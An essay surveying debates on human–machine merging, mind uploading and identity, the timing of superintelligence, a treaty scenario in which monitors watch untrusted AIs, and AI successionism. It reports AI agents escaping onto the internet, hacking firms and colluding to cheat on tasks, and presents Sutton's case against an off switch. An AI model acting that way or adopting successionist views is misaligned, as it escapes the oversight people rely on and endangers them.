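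Elon Musk, who founded the brain-interface company Neuralink, has said that merging with machines could keep humans from becoming obsolete. Hyperdimensional's *Humanity's Next Leap*, an essay by a technology commentator, argues that strict limits on AI would require unprecedented government surveillance and coercion, and that people will probably need to merge with machines to keep their grasp on the world.

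Altman uses "merge" so loosely that his argument is hard to test. He wrote that people could plug electrodes into their brains or "just become really close friends with a chatbot". He also thought the merge had already begun, because phones controlled what people did and search engines determined what they thought. He regretted this, and said he had become angrier and could no longer concentrate as he once had. If that was an early merge, software was controlling people, and it is unclear why a closer connection would put people in control.

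He has since softened the idea without dropping it. TechRadar's *We are past the event horizon* quotes his 2025 remark that "the merge happens slowly". In May 2026, he wrote that OpenAI wanted to build tools to "augment and elevate people", not entities to replace them (The Nation, 2026).

Merging would prevent the conflict Altman feared only if it covered nearly all powerful AI systems as well as nearly all people. Companies can run AI agents without connecting them to anyone's brain and have no obvious reason to stop, so unmerged systems would still exist even if a million people merged.

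Merged people would also be much slower than machines. Suppose a task takes an unaided brain 100 hours, and a merged mind passes 99% of the work to a machine part that runs a million times faster. The machine part finishes in under half a second, but the brain still needs an hour for its 1%. The merged mind is therefore about 100 times faster than an ordinary person, but a machine working alone would be about 10,000 times faster than the merged mind. In general, if the brain does a fraction *h* of the work and the machine part is *s* times faster, the merged mind speeds up by a factor of 1/(*h* + (1 − *h*)/*s*), which can never exceed 1/*h*, however fast the machine becomes.

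Kurzweil himself predicted that the biological portion of human intelligence would become "of increasingly little consequence", and Agar calls the remaining neurons "rapidly obsolescing adjuncts". The human part might still matter by supplying the aims, much as a company's owner can direct employees who are all more able, but only if the machine part reliably pursues those aims. Ensuring that it does is the alignment problem again, so merging cannot substitute for solving it.

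The biological brain is the slow part of a merged mind, so keeping up with machines would mean replacing it. Chalmers (2014) writes in *Mind Uploading*, an excerpt from his 2010 paper on the singularity, that people who want to match nonbiological systems "will probably have to dispense with our biological core entirely". Merging is therefore a lasting answer to displacement by machines only if a person can survive without a biological brain.

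Brain interfaces in 2026 are nowhere near this. Implanted electrodes let some paralysed people move a cursor or a robotic arm by trying to move, or produce text or a synthetic voice by trying to speak. Other implants send signals inwards, to restore some hearing or reduce the tremor of Parkinson's disease. No implant is known to have made a healthy person much more intelligent, and no one can replace a human brain region with a chip that does everything the region did. Investors are interested nonetheless. *The Merge is a Business Plan* (2026), a hostile blog post, reports that in January OpenAI led an investment in Merge Labs, Altman's own brain-interface start-up. Altman now has a financial reason, as well as a philosophical one, to speak well of merging.

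### Replacing a brain piece by piece

Chalmers asks whether an upload would be conscious and whether it would be the same person as the original. To answer both questions, he imagines tiny robots entering a brain. Each robot attaches to one neuron, learns how it responds to inputs and which other neurons it connects to, and replaces the neuron once it can imitate it well enough. The robot may pass the processing to an outside computer by radio. It then moves to another neuron, and the process continues until the computer does everything the brain did.

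This would be impossible if neurons did something that no computer can calculate, but Chalmers assumes that they do not. On that assumption, the patient behaves exactly as they would have without the procedure and says at every stage that nothing has changed.

If a person's neurons were gradually replaced with artificial parts, consciousness might vanish suddenly, but then replacing one neuron, or one piece of a neuron, would make the difference between a full inner life and none. Consciousness might instead fade, in which case someone halfway through might see only in black and white while sincerely insisting that the colours looked normal. Chalmers finds both possibilities hard to believe and concludes that consciousness would most likely remain throughout.

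Agar finds fading easier to imagine. People with Alzheimer's disease tend to notice their decline when they fail at something they used to do. Someone whose implants did everything correctly would never fail, so they might never notice their mind shrinking. The comparison makes fading easier to understand but does not show that it is likely, and Chalmers had already accepted that it was logically possible.

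His argument about identity uses an imaginary patient called Dave. Each month, surgeons replace 1% of Dave's brain with silicon circuits that do the same work.

1. The person after each replacement is the same person as before it.
2. If *a* is the same person as *b*, and *b* is the same person as *c*, then *a* is the same person as *c*.
3. Therefore the person with a wholly artificial brain, after 100 months, is Dave.

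Anyone who rejects the first premise has to say that a single replacement can kill Dave. But the surgeons could replace as little as one neuron at a time, and if losing one neuron could kill him, ordinary cell death might be killing people all the time. Chalmers adds that if Dave stays conscious throughout, one continuous stream of experience connects the man who enters the clinic to the one who leaves it.

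Weir replies that he could probably survive having 1% of his brain replaced by a Lego brick, since people survive comparable head injuries, but that he could not survive with a brain made entirely of Lego. Surviving the first replacement therefore does not guarantee surviving the ninetieth. Unlike Lego, Dave's circuits do what his neurons did, but this helps only if preserving the function preserves the person, which is what Chalmers was trying to prove. Weir also cites Joseph Corabi and Susan Schneider's objection that even if there is experience at every moment of the process, the early experience might be Dave's and the later experience someone else's.

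These objections show that Chalmers has not proved his conclusion, but they do not show that Dave dies. A pessimist could avoid naming the month in which Dave dies by saying that survival comes in degrees and that he dies slowly over eight years. Chalmers answers that the ordinary replacement of matter in the brain might then be slowly killing everyone, which seems a hard conclusion to accept in order to reject gradual uploading.

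The next dispute is over whether the speed of replacement matters. If Dave survives a replacement that takes years, it is hard to see why he would not survive one that takes hours or seconds, and Chalmers uses this to make a case for instant uploading as well. Keith Wiley and Randal Koene go further and claim that gradual replacement is equivalent to scanning a brain and building a copy. They estimate that replacing 1,000 neurons a second would take about 1,000 days, and they see no faster rate at which the person could suddenly fail to survive.

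Weber argues in *Selective Optimism about Mind-Uploading* that gradual replacement can preserve an object's identity when sudden replacement does not. A car remains the same car if mechanics change its parts one at a time over the years. If they throw away every part overnight and assemble the same model from new ones, the owner has a new car. Weber thinks the difference is causal, since an object that persists largely causes its own later states. A brain that changes slowly does this, but a brain replaced all at once hardly does. On this view, a person can reasonably accept gradual uploading but refuse to be scanned and copied.

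### The problem of the duplicate

A future scanner might copy a brain without harming it. Chalmers imagines a man named Dave being scanned this way, and calls the man who gets up from the scanner BioDave and the upload DigiDave. Most people would say that BioDave is Dave and keeps Dave's friends and possessions, which makes DigiDave someone else. But if DigiDave is not Dave while BioDave is alive, it is hard to see how killing BioDave could turn DigiDave into Dave. By this reasoning, anyone who uploads by destroying their brain dies and leaves a copy behind.

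In *Would You Survive a Merger with AI?* (Nautilus, 2019), an extract from her book *Artificial You*, Schneider uses the same problem to challenge Kurzweil's idea that a person is a pattern. Her example comes from Robert Sawyer's novel *Mindscan*, in which Jake Sullivan, who has an inoperable brain tumour, pays a company to copy his mind into an android. He expects to wake up cured but finds himself still in the scanner with the tumour. The android takes over his legal identity, and the company sends Jake to live out his days on the moon. The man and the android share a pattern, but only one of them can be Jake, so Schneider concludes that having the same pattern is not enough to make someone the same person. Kurzweil could add that a person must follow an unbroken path through space and time, but then nobody could survive by being copied into a computer.

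Gradual replacement seems to avoid this problem because it leaves only one Dave, but the problem returns if the surgeons keep every neuron they remove and later reassemble them. One candidate would then have Dave's original brain, and another would have his unbroken history. A defender of gradual uploading would have to explain why the unbroken history counts for more.

Schneider also worries about enhancement itself. Many philosophers think people survive by carrying forward their memories, beliefs and personality. If so, an implant that greatly changed these could end a person's life even if whoever remained was conscious and pleased with the result. She and Turner imagine a clinic in 2045 that sells a package called "Merge", which moves all of a customer's mental functions to the cloud over five years but might replace the customer in the process.

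Chalmers thinks a person could survive even a complete redesign of the mind if it happened gradually, with reasonable continuity at each stage. Growing up gives this view some support, since a small child becomes an adult with a very different mind and nobody thinks the child has died. But Chalmers again infers that a person who survives each step survives the whole process, and Weir attacks that inference.

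Philosophers disagree about such cases. Chalmers cites a 2009 survey that asked 931 philosophers about a teletransporter, a machine that destroys a body and builds an exact duplicate from new matter. 38% accepted or leaned towards the view that the traveller survives, and 31% that the traveller dies. Chalmers would happily choose gradual uploading over life in an increasingly slow biological body, but he would hesitate to let a scan destroy his brain.

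### Whether survival is what matters

Derek Parfit, whose *Reasons and Persons* (1984) shaped much of this debate, thought that people were wrong to care about identity rather than psychological continuity. Weir explains his reasoning with a case of double uploading. Suppose that a computer carries on someone's memories, character and plans so well that the upload counts as the same person. Now suppose that technicians load the same mind onto a second computer. The uploads cannot both be the original person, since they are two separate people, and neither has the better claim. So the original person no longer exists, only because the technicians made a second upload. Yet the first upload is exactly as it would have been otherwise. Parfit asked, "how can a double success be a failure?" He concluded that the psychological continuity both uploads have is what matters.

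This makes duplication much less alarming. DigiDave may not be Dave, but he has most of what Dave had reason to care about. Similarly, someone who buys Schneider's "Merge" package may lose less than she fears, as long as enough of her psychology carries over.

Weir argues that transhumanists cannot accept this comfort without giving up something else. They promise people a personal escape from death and a wonderful future, which appeals to ordinary self-concern. But when asked how an upload could be the same person, they answer that a person is only a pattern of memories and dispositions. If Parfit is right, people who accept that answer should care less about whether they personally survive. He thought continuity deserved only modest concern, and less as the connections weakened.

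Transhumanists could borrow a reply from Ernest Sosa, who argues that someone who loves cubes and then learns that cubes are solids with six square faces should start valuing such solids rather than stop loving cubes. Weir compares this with someone who prizes amethyst because it magically prevents drunkenness, and who has good reason to reconsider on learning that it is ordinary violet quartz. Weir's comparison is probably too harsh, because many people who do not believe in a soul still want to be alive next year. But it shows that a theory of what people are can change how much they should care about surviving.

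Parfit's view also gives people a reason to prefer modest enhancements, since every large change weakens the continuity they are supposed to value. If continuity matters only to a degree, there is less difference between living on and leaving heirs.

### Agar's wager

Agar tries to show that people should refuse to upload even if they think they would probably survive. His doubt is about consciousness and comes from the philosopher John Searle. Searle imagines sitting in a room with a rule book in English that tells him which Chinese characters to pass out in response to the ones that come in. People outside believe that someone in the room understands Chinese, but he does not understand a word. Searle thinks that computers are in the same position, and if he is right, an upload would have no thoughts at all. Agar sets out the choice like this:

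| Choice | If computers can think | If they cannot |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the biological brain | You live, with only the enhancements a brain can take | You live, with the same enhancements |
| Upload and destroy the brain | You live, with vastly greater powers | You are dead, and a machine without thoughts replaces you |

Agar claims that uploading is irrational even for someone who is 80% sure that computers can think. If death has a value of zero, an enhanced biological life has value *L*, and life as a successful upload has value *U*, then uploading is worth 0.8*U* on average. It is therefore the better bet whenever *U* is more than 1.25 times *L*. The life of a mind millions of times more powerful might seem to exceed that threshold easily.

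Agar therefore argues that the gain would be much smaller from the person's own point of view. Most people would not value $100 million a hundred times as much as $1 million, because the first million already buys much of what they want. Similarly, safe enhancements would give people longer lives, better health and more ease in learning languages, and few people have desires that only a vast intelligence could satisfy. He also suspects that uploading might change what people care about. He expects medicine to defeat ageing before anyone can upload, which would make *L* large. But he accepts that someone dying of an untreatable disease might reasonably take the risk.

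In his reply, *Searle's Wager*, Neil Levy objects that a rule against doing anything that might entail death cannot guide action, because too many actions might. This is a good objection to any rule that applies to every risk above zero. But Agar also admits that a tiny probability of death might not be enough, and few people would cross a road with a one in five chance of being killed. The wager's weaker point is its assumption that staying biological is safe. If Altman is right that AI will displace people who do not merge, *L* may be small, which would make uploading the better bet even at poor odds.

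### What an experiment could show

Experiments could at least narrow the dispute about consciousness. Schneider proposes a "chip test", in which surgeons replace brain tissue that supports some aspect of experience with a chip, and researchers then ask the patient what has changed. If patients reported that part of their experience had gone, that would be evidence that chips of that kind cannot support it. A report that nothing had changed would show much less, because if the chip did exactly the same work as the tissue, the patient would give the same report whether or not the experience remained. Neuroscientists may also discover whether computers can reproduce what neurons do, and how detailed the reproduction would have to be. If computers cannot do this, the kind of uploading that Chalmers defends is impossible.

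No comparable test exists for identity. DigiDave remembers Dave's childhood and says that he is Dave, but he would say so just as sincerely if Dave had died in the scanner. Chalmers predicts that most people will regard gradual uploading as survival once they have friends who have done it and behave normally. He is probably right, but Corabi and Schneider point out that those friends' families would react the same way to an indistinguishable replacement. Some transhumanists hope that a superintelligence will work out the answer. Weir doubts this, because if identity is something beyond a person's physical and psychological characteristics, no amount of computing power could deduce it from them. Parfit's view implies that there is nothing beyond those characteristics to discover.

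Turner and Schneider therefore recommend "metaphysical humility". They want regulators to require companies selling brain enhancements to tell customers about the dispute over identity, just as drug companies must disclose medical risks. They also suggest counselling of the kind many American medical centres require before a genetic test.

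## The case for superintelligence, but only when it is safe

Many transhumanists hoped that a superintelligence would cure diseases and stop ageing, which would benefit even people who never merged with a machine. But in the early 2000s, a few of them concluded that a badly made superintelligence could kill everyone, and that people should not build one until they knew how to make it safe. They still wanted a posthuman future, and they have argued ever since about how long to wait for it.

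### Yudkowsky's change of mind

Eliezer Yudkowsky, now the best-known advocate of stopping the development of superintelligence, at first wanted to speed it up. In *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams* (1998), he recalled reading in Vernor Vinge's *True Names* that history was heading for a place "where extrapolation breaks down". He decided that Vinge was right and knew how he would spend the rest of his life.

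A few months later Yudkowsky published an essay called "Staring into the Singularity". In *Sites*, the message announcing it, he offered readers an "Interim Meaning Of Life": "Get to the Singularity as fast as possible!" (Yudkowsky, 1996). He also described smarter-than-human beings as utterly incomprehensible and thought it futile to discuss life after the singularity.

In blog posts from 2008, Yudkowsky explained why he had hurried towards a singularity even though he could not know what would come after it. He had assumed that if moral truths existed, a sufficiently intelligent machine would find them and act on them, and that if none existed, nothing of value could be lost. Delay therefore seemed the main danger. In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (1999) listed the technologies and resources that people would need to reach the singularity, and proposed an institution to do the work.

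Greater intelligence need not make a machine more moral if intelligence is only skill at achieving goals. A chess program keeps the same goal of winning as it gets better at chess, and a machine could understand human morality perfectly without being motivated to follow it. Nick Bostrom named this idea the orthogonality thesis, which holds that nearly any level of intelligence can go with nearly any final goal. If it is true, a superintelligence will be good only if its makers manage to give it good goals.

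Yudkowsky called a machine with such goals a Friendly AI. In "Creating Friendly AI" (2001), he argued that programmers should build one instead of trying to restrain a hostile mind with rules. It would treat whatever they told it about its goals as fallible evidence of what they meant. It would then have its own reason to accept corrections, because it would learn more from each one about the goal it was trying to serve.

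In "Coherent Extrapolated Volition" (2004), Yudkowsky considered what goal a superintelligence should have. Suppose a man who wants a diamond asks for box A, not knowing that the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky thought that in one sense the man wants box B, since he would have asked for it if he had known. He proposed that a superintelligence should work out in the same way what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished to be, and should act only where those wishes agreed. This would prevent a few programmers from imposing their own values for ever.

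Nobody knows how to do that calculation, and it might not give a usable answer, since two people of different faiths could disagree more the longer they thought. Even a perfect description of the right goal would be useless unless engineers could make a machine pursue it. Yudkowsky imagined programmers writing a goal system they understood. AI companies instead adjust billions of numbers in a network until its outputs score well. This rewards good behaviour, but many goals could produce the same behaviour in training and very different behaviour afterwards.

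The Singularity Institute turned to safety along with him, and by 2025, as MIRI, it had become much more pessimistic. Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025), in *The Problem*, argue in four steps:

1. AI progress will not stop at the human level.
2. A superintelligence will very likely pursue goals.
3. Those goals will very likely be the wrong ones.
4. Building a superintelligence with the wrong goals would be lethally dangerous.

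The fourth step does not require the machine to hate anyone, because a machine with almost any large goal would have a use for energy and raw materials and a reason to stop people from switching it off. The third step is harder to establish, because it depends on how closely training shapes a machine's goals, which researchers can so far measure only partly. MIRI's researchers nevertheless conclude that if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like current methods, "the expected outcome is human extinction". They think a sufficiently aggressive policy could still prevent this.

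Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a bestseller published in September 2025, that nations should sign a treaty with no end date banning advanced AI, the computing infrastructure that supports it, and research into better algorithms. Yet Bostrom (2026) observes in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that they still seem to want superintelligence eventually. They suggest genetically engineering a team of extraordinarily intelligent people to guide humanity through the transition.

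Yudkowsky still holds the transhumanist aims of enhancing human intelligence and eventually surpassing it, but he no longer believes that the fastest route is the best. He now puts biological enhancement before machines. Vinge's worry that enhanced people might be more dangerous than well-made machines applies to this plan too, although a small team under public scrutiny would be easier to supervise than a superintelligence.

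### Counting everyone who might ever live

Bostrom came to rank safety above speed by counting lives. His paper "Astronomical Waste" (2003) begins with an apparent case for speed. Stars are burning fuel that could support people, so every year of delay in settling the universe prevents lives that would have been worth living. In one of his more cautious estimates, ten billion people could live around each of ten trillion stars in the local supercluster of galaxies. If each person lives for a century, one second of delay means about 30 trillion people never live.

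But the stars will burn for billions of years, so even a long delay loses only a small fraction of the total, whereas extinction loses all of it. Suppose that a civilisation spread across those stars would last for a billion years, with the same number of people throughout. A delay of 10 million years would then lose at most 1% of its value, and lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point would gain about 1%. On these assumptions, people should be willing to wait 10 million years to make extinction one percentage point less likely.

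This conclusion requires giving people who may never exist as much weight as people who do. On the figures above, the eight billion people alive today count for less than a thousandth of a second of delay, so the fact that they would all die during the wait hardly affects the result. The calculation also assumes that waiting is safe. If every century of waiting carried a 0.1% risk of some other permanent catastrophe, a thousand years would cancel the percentage point gained by the delay.

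### Counting only people alive now

In his 2026 paper, Bostrom considers only the interests of people alive today. He rejects the common comparison between building superintelligence and playing Russian roulette, because someone who declines to play roulette is safe. About 170,000 people already die every day, and everyone else now alive will die within decades unless something changes. He instead compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who must decide whether to risk surgery.

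The simplest version of his argument compares building superintelligence immediately with never building it. Let *L*₀ be the average number of years people have left without superintelligence, *L*₁ the number they would have with a successful one, and *x* the probability that it kills everyone at once. Never building it gives *L*₀ years. Building it gives (1 − *x*)*L*₁ years on average, which is more whenever

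*x* < 1 − *L*₀/*L*₁.

Bostrom sets *L*₀ at 40 years, roughly the gap between global life expectancy and the median age. For *L*₁, he assumes medicine would keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old in a rich country. About 0.07% of such people die each year, and at that constant rate a person would live around 1,400 more years on average. The threshold is 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the threshold would still be 1 − 40/60, or 33%.

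In practice people could also wait while safety research lowers the risk. A year's wait costs the average person a 2.5% chance of dying first, so it is worthwhile only while research raises the chance of a safe launch by more than about that proportion. Suppose that the risk starts at 50% and falls by a fixed share each year. Bostrom's simple model, with his figures for lifespan, then gives these results:

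| Yearly fall in the remaining risk | Best time to go ahead | Risk at that time |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | Immediately | 50% |
| 10% | After about 9 years | 19% |
| 50% | After about 4 years | 3% |
| 90% | After less than 2 years | 1% |

The longest waits come when safety research is neither very slow nor very fast, and in Bostrom's results even these are usually under ten years. If research is very slow, waiting achieves too little to justify the deaths in the meantime, and if it is very fast, the risk is soon low. People who would refuse a coin flip between doubling their remaining lifespan and dying at once should wait somewhat longer. So should people who care less about the distant future, unless life after superintelligence would be so much better that they want it to start sooner.

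Bostrom also expects safety research to go fastest once researchers have the finished system to study. In many of his models, the best strategy is therefore to develop the capability quickly and then pause for months or a few years before full deployment, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". This is probably the hardest moment to pause, because the owners would have an enormously valuable machine ready to use and their rivals might be close behind. Bostrom also warns that a badly implemented pause could do more harm than good.

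Maximising expected lifespan means treating a 97% risk that everyone dies the same as a certainty that 97% of people die. If superintelligence killed 97% of humanity and gave the rest 1,400 years each, the average would be 42 years, compared with 40 without superintelligence. Hardly anyone would accept that bargain, so expected lifespan cannot be all that matters, even to someone who ignores future generations.

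The gamble is also unequal, because an 85-year-old has roughly a one in ten chance of dying during a one-year delay, while a healthy 20-year-old has less than a one in a thousand chance. Bostrom accepts that people who are old, sick or poor have more reason to hurry, and argues that giving priority to the worst off would shorten the optimal delay. But unlike a heart patient, who consents to their own operation, a company that launched a superintelligence would be deciding for everyone, including people who would have refused.

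In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström calls Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* an argument for AI accelerationism, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. The label fits Bostrom's advice to develop the capability quickly, but not the pause that follows. In a note opening the forum version of the paper, Bostrom cautions that he left out the effects on existential risk and that other important factors would affect which timeline is best overall.

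His two papers are consistent because they address different questions. A delay of millions of years can be worthwhile if all possible people count equally, but a delay of more than ten years seldom is if only existing people count. Most people probably care about both groups, and neither calculation shows how much weight to give each.

### AI 2040 and Plan A

A group of forecasters has proposed a delay of about a decade, for reasons that have more to do with politics than with either calculation. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, describes a future in which governments handle AI well. The non-profit's earlier scenario, "AI 2027", ended in either human extinction or an irreversible concentration of power. The new one follows what the group calls Plan A, under which superintelligence arrives in 2040. The group estimates that in this scenario it would have arrived in 2030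 without intervention by the US and Chinese governments.

The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the text but is not listed as an author, explains the plan in *Introducing Plan A* (2026). It goes roughly like this:

1. In 2029 the United States and China agree not to race. They trace existing AI chips, take joint control of the supply of new ones, and move them all to data centres that both sides can inspect.
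2. From the early 2030s they let companies train more capable AIs, raising the permitted limit at the same rate in both countries. All AI research is public.
3. In the mid-2030s they pause at AIs about as able as the greatest human geniuses. These AIs work on alignment inside secure data centres, where other AIs and human monitors watch them.
4. Around 2040, once researchers are very sure that the AIs are aligned, governments give them final control over such things as nuclear weapons. Human leaders keep control of ordinary policy.
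5. The AIs then develop superintelligence. If they think they need until 2100 to do this safely, Alexander would let them have until 2100.

Alexander gives several reasons not to wait much longer before the handover. Arms-control agreements tend to collapse, and the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran lasted barely two years before the United States left it. The group expects inspectors to find 98.5% of existing chips, and it calculates that a secret project using the other 1.5% would need more than a decade to produce a dangerous superintelligence. Better chips and algorithms would eventually let people train dangerous AI on hardware too small to find. Meanwhile, people would remain exposed to nuclear war and engineered pandemics. The calculation in "Astronomical Waste" leaves out these risks of delay, which grow with time.

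Plan A would still bring enormous change. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, which summarizes an interview with the group's founder, Daniel Kokotajlo, describes an economy that roughly doubles every year and an America where only 8% of people do paid work by the mid-2030s. Alexander hopes for cancer cures by 2035. He argues that accelerationists should be pleased with this pace, because most of them expect slower progress even without a treaty.

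The plan relies heavily on the third step. Researchers would ask AIs they do not fully trust to help make AIs trustworthy, and a dishonest AI as clever as the best human scientists might give advice whose flaws nobody could find. Alexander answers that monitors could get useful work out of such AIs and use it to build ones that deserve more trust. This could work, but it assumes that the monitors catch sabotage early. Making the research public would also give the latest methods to anyone with hidden chips. The group calls Plan A "the least bad plan we currently know of". Some critics reject any handover, even to benevolent machines, because it would end human self-rule.

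Supporters of a pause also disagree about what AI researchers should do before governments agree to one. Alexander opposes campaigns that focus on persuading researchers and companies to stop unilaterally and raise awareness. In *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, Mowshowitz (2026) replies that people need a very good reason to keep building something that might kill everyone, although he thinks the two positions differ less in practice than they seem to.

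### Alexander and Pinker

The psychologist Steven Pinker had called most AI doom scenarios preposterous, and in September 2026 Alexander challenged him to a public debate. Pinker declined in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026) because he thinks such debates reward clever put-downs and do little to find the truth. He gave his arguments in writing instead. Alexander answered on 6 October in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* (2026), and Pinker replied at length in November.

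In his letter, Alexander rejects both haste and a permanent ban. He wants to give scientists the time and resources to solve alignment, and he thinks that banning smarter-than-human AI forever would condemn humanity to "a permanent civilizational childhood or an early grave", a passage the critic Émile Torres quotes in *Would the Singularity Foment War?* (2026). Pinker does not want a ban either. *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl* (Robbins, 2026), a satirical scorecard, notes that both men think AI is dangerous and want governments to regulate it. They disagree about what kind of thing a superintelligence would be.

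Pinker objects to treating intelligence as a single quantity that rises from animals through humans to an all-knowing machine. He thinks any intelligent system is a mechanism that is good at some problems and bad at others, and can learn about the world only by observation and experiment. Alexander replies that GPT-6 is plainly more intelligent than GPT-3, and that newer models have improved at translation, poetry and forecasting together, often without specific training in each. He also reminds Pinker of his failed predictions. In 2022, for example, Pinker doubted that larger models would overcome errors such as failing to add one trophy to two, but GPT-4 overcame them easily.

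Alexander is right that AI has improved far more than Pinker expected, but Pinker's point about experiments still holds. Alexander cites an OpenAI model's solution of the Navier-Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, but such a problem can be solved without a laboratory. A drug against ageing needs trials, and nobody can learn its effects over 50 years by reasoning alone. If the need for experiments limits a superintelligence this much, it would be less able to conquer the world quickly, but it would also take longer to deliver the 1,400-year lives in Bostrom's calculation.

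Pinker's other main argument, made in *Enlightenment Now* (2018), is that intelligence is the ability to achieve goals and does not supply the goals, so a brilliant machine need not want to dominate anyone. The same distinction led Yudkowsky to fear superintelligence. Pinker infers that machines will not want power unless someone gives them that desire, while Yudkowsky infers that they will not want what is good for people unless someone succeeds in making them want it. Pinker's inference overlooks that a machine can seek power as a means to some other goal. Whether machines will seek enough power to threaten humanity also depends on their goals and on how closely people supervise them.

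Pinker expects engineers to test machines before trusting them with anything important. Events in 2026 suggest that testing is less reliable than he thinks. Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) describe OpenAI agents that got onto the internet without permission and, by July, were hacking other companies. The agents worked together to cheat on tasks and acquire resources. According to Robbins, Pinker is also reassured that AI depends on people for chips and electricity, while Alexander expects people to hand over control voluntarily. The OpenAI agents still depended on people for those supplies, so the incident is better evidence that AIs will misbehave than that they could defeat humanity.

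The two men also disagree about whether anyone can put a number on the danger. Pinker (2026), in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, notes that Alexander has put the chance of AI wiping out humanity at between one in five and one in three, and Robbins quotes Pinker as calling such estimates "moods with decimal points". Pinker is right that there is no record of past superintelligences from which to calculate a frequency. But governments have to decide what to permit, and in doing so they treat the risk as either acceptable or not. Suppose that Alexander's estimates are ten times too high and the true risk is 2 or 3%. That is low enough to go ahead at once in Bostrom's simple model if only existing people count, unless safety research is very fast. If all possible people count, the same risk justifies waiting for millions of years, provided that the wait is safe and removes the risk.

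## The case for letting machines succeed humanity

Yudkowsky and Pinker disagree about whether machines are likely to wipe out humanity, but both think it would be a catastrophe. A small group of technologists expects the far future to belong to machines and thinks this could be a good outcome even if no humans survived.

In Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026), the journalist Sigal Samuel defines "AI successionists" as people who think AI is humanity's rightful heir and the next step in cosmic evolution. By her account, they think it wrong to hold AIs down, or even to align them with human values, because AIs could become morally superior to humans. They would hand the world over to AI even if humanity died out as a result. Not everyone who gets the label accepts all of this, and their reasons differ a good deal.

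### Moravec's children and de Garis's gods

Hans Moravec predicted in *Mind Children* (1988) that humanity's "own artificial progeny" would take its place. He argued that our distant ancestors passed on almost everything through their genes, but people now keep a vast stock of knowledge in brains, libraries and computers, and machines do more to maintain it every year. Once machines can repair, reproduce and improve themselves, he argued, culture can keep developing without human biology. Moravec called this a "genetic takeover", an idea he took from the chemist Graham Cairns-Smith, who thought that the earliest living things were clay crystals and that organic molecules later displaced them.

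Moravec saw this as an inheritance more than a defeat. The robots would carry on what people had begun, and humans would enjoy the fruits of their work for a while before fading away like elderly parents. *No Loyalty to DNA*, Brad Leithauser's review of the book, described life branching into an organic and an inorganic empire. That is gentler than Moravec's own account, in which cultural change sweeps the human race away.

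Most parents hope their children will outlive and outdo them. But people grow old and die whether or not they have children, and the people who replace them are much like them. Humanity as a whole is not dying of old age. A robot might also inherit everything people know without caring about anything they cared about.

In his 2008 paper *The Artilect War*, Hugo de Garis expected the change to be violent. He worked on building artificial brains and called the coming machines "artilects", short for artificial intellects. He estimated that a human brain processes at most about 10¹⁶ bits a second, since it has 100 billion neurons with 10,000 connections each, and each connection carries up to 10 bits a second. A hand-held device that stored one bit on every atom could process 10⁴⁰. He expected Moore's law to lead to such devices by about 2020, which did not happen.

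De Garis predicted that humanity would split into Cosmists, who want to build artilects, Terrans, who want to stop them, and Cyborgs, who want to become artilects by adding parts to their own brains. The Terrans would fear that artilects might exterminate humans as pests, and they would have to strike before the machines grew too strong. The Cosmists would expect the attack and arm themselves. He thought the war would kill billions. *Artilects and Cosmists vs Terrans*, a 1997 post on the extropians' mailing list, pointed out that Moravec had expected the machines to move into space and leave the Earth alone for some time.

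The Cosmists' moral argument is that humans live for 80 years in a universe with a trillion trillion stars, and that a being able to explore and understand that universe would be much greater than a human. De Garis added that curiosity, profit and military rivalry would make artilects very hard to stop. These motives might explain why people would build artilects, but they do not show that people should.

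He was torn himself. He used to ask his audiences whether humanity should build artilects despite the risk of extermination, and usually between 40 and 60% said yes. People who choose to attend a talk about godlike machines are not typical, but the share who accepted such a plainly stated risk is still striking.

### Page, Sutton and Faggella

In April 2026, Elon Musk told a jury that OpenAI exists because Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, insulted him (Fortune, 2026). Musk was suing OpenAI for betraying its non-profit mission. He testified that he had once asked Page what would happen if AI wiped out all humans. According to Dawn's *Musk says OpenAI owes its takeoff to his connections*, Musk said that Page thought this would be fine as long as AI survived, and called him a "speciesist" for objecting. Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026) explains that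 the word meant Musk cared more about humans than about a potentially sentient AI.

Musk had an interest in telling the story this way, and Page does not seem to have published his own version. But the physicist Max Tegmark wrote in *Life 3.0* (2017) that he heard the two men argue at a party in Napa Valley and that Page accused Musk of being speciesist. As Tegmark remembered it, Page argued that digital life was the natural and desirable next step in cosmic evolution, and that the outcome would almost certainly be good if people let digital minds be free. This view is more hopeful than the indifference to extinction that Musk describes.

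Richard Sutton, who shared the Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, has argued for succession in public. He gave a talk called "AI Succession" in 2023, and Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman* quotes him as saying that succession is "inevitable" and that "we should not resist" it, although the machines might displace humans from existence. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he gave his reasons for thinking it inevitable:

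1. No government or consensus controls what humanity as a whole does.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They will not stop at the human level.
4. Over time, the most intelligent agents gain the most resources and power.

The first step is weaker than it looks, because a few governments could stop AI development without controlling everything else. Plan A, for example, requires the United States and China to agree on chips. The fourth step is also doubtful when applied to humans, since the most intelligent people seldom rule, but the gap between people and a superintelligence might be large enough to make it true.

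Sutton also makes a moral argument, close to Moravec's, that AIs are like children. He asks whether parents would want a button that turned off a child who did the wrong thing. Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'* reprints this from an October 2025 *Wall Street Journal* essay by David A. Price. When Price asked whether he would be at peace with AIs wiping out humanity, Sutton answered that he did not think there was "anything sacred about human DNA". This does not address the obvious objection that killing eight billion people would be wrong even if their DNA is not sacred. Frank Landymore's *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind* reports on the same essay, but its headline does not fit Sutton, who speaks openly and accepts the possibility of human extinction more than he hopes for it.

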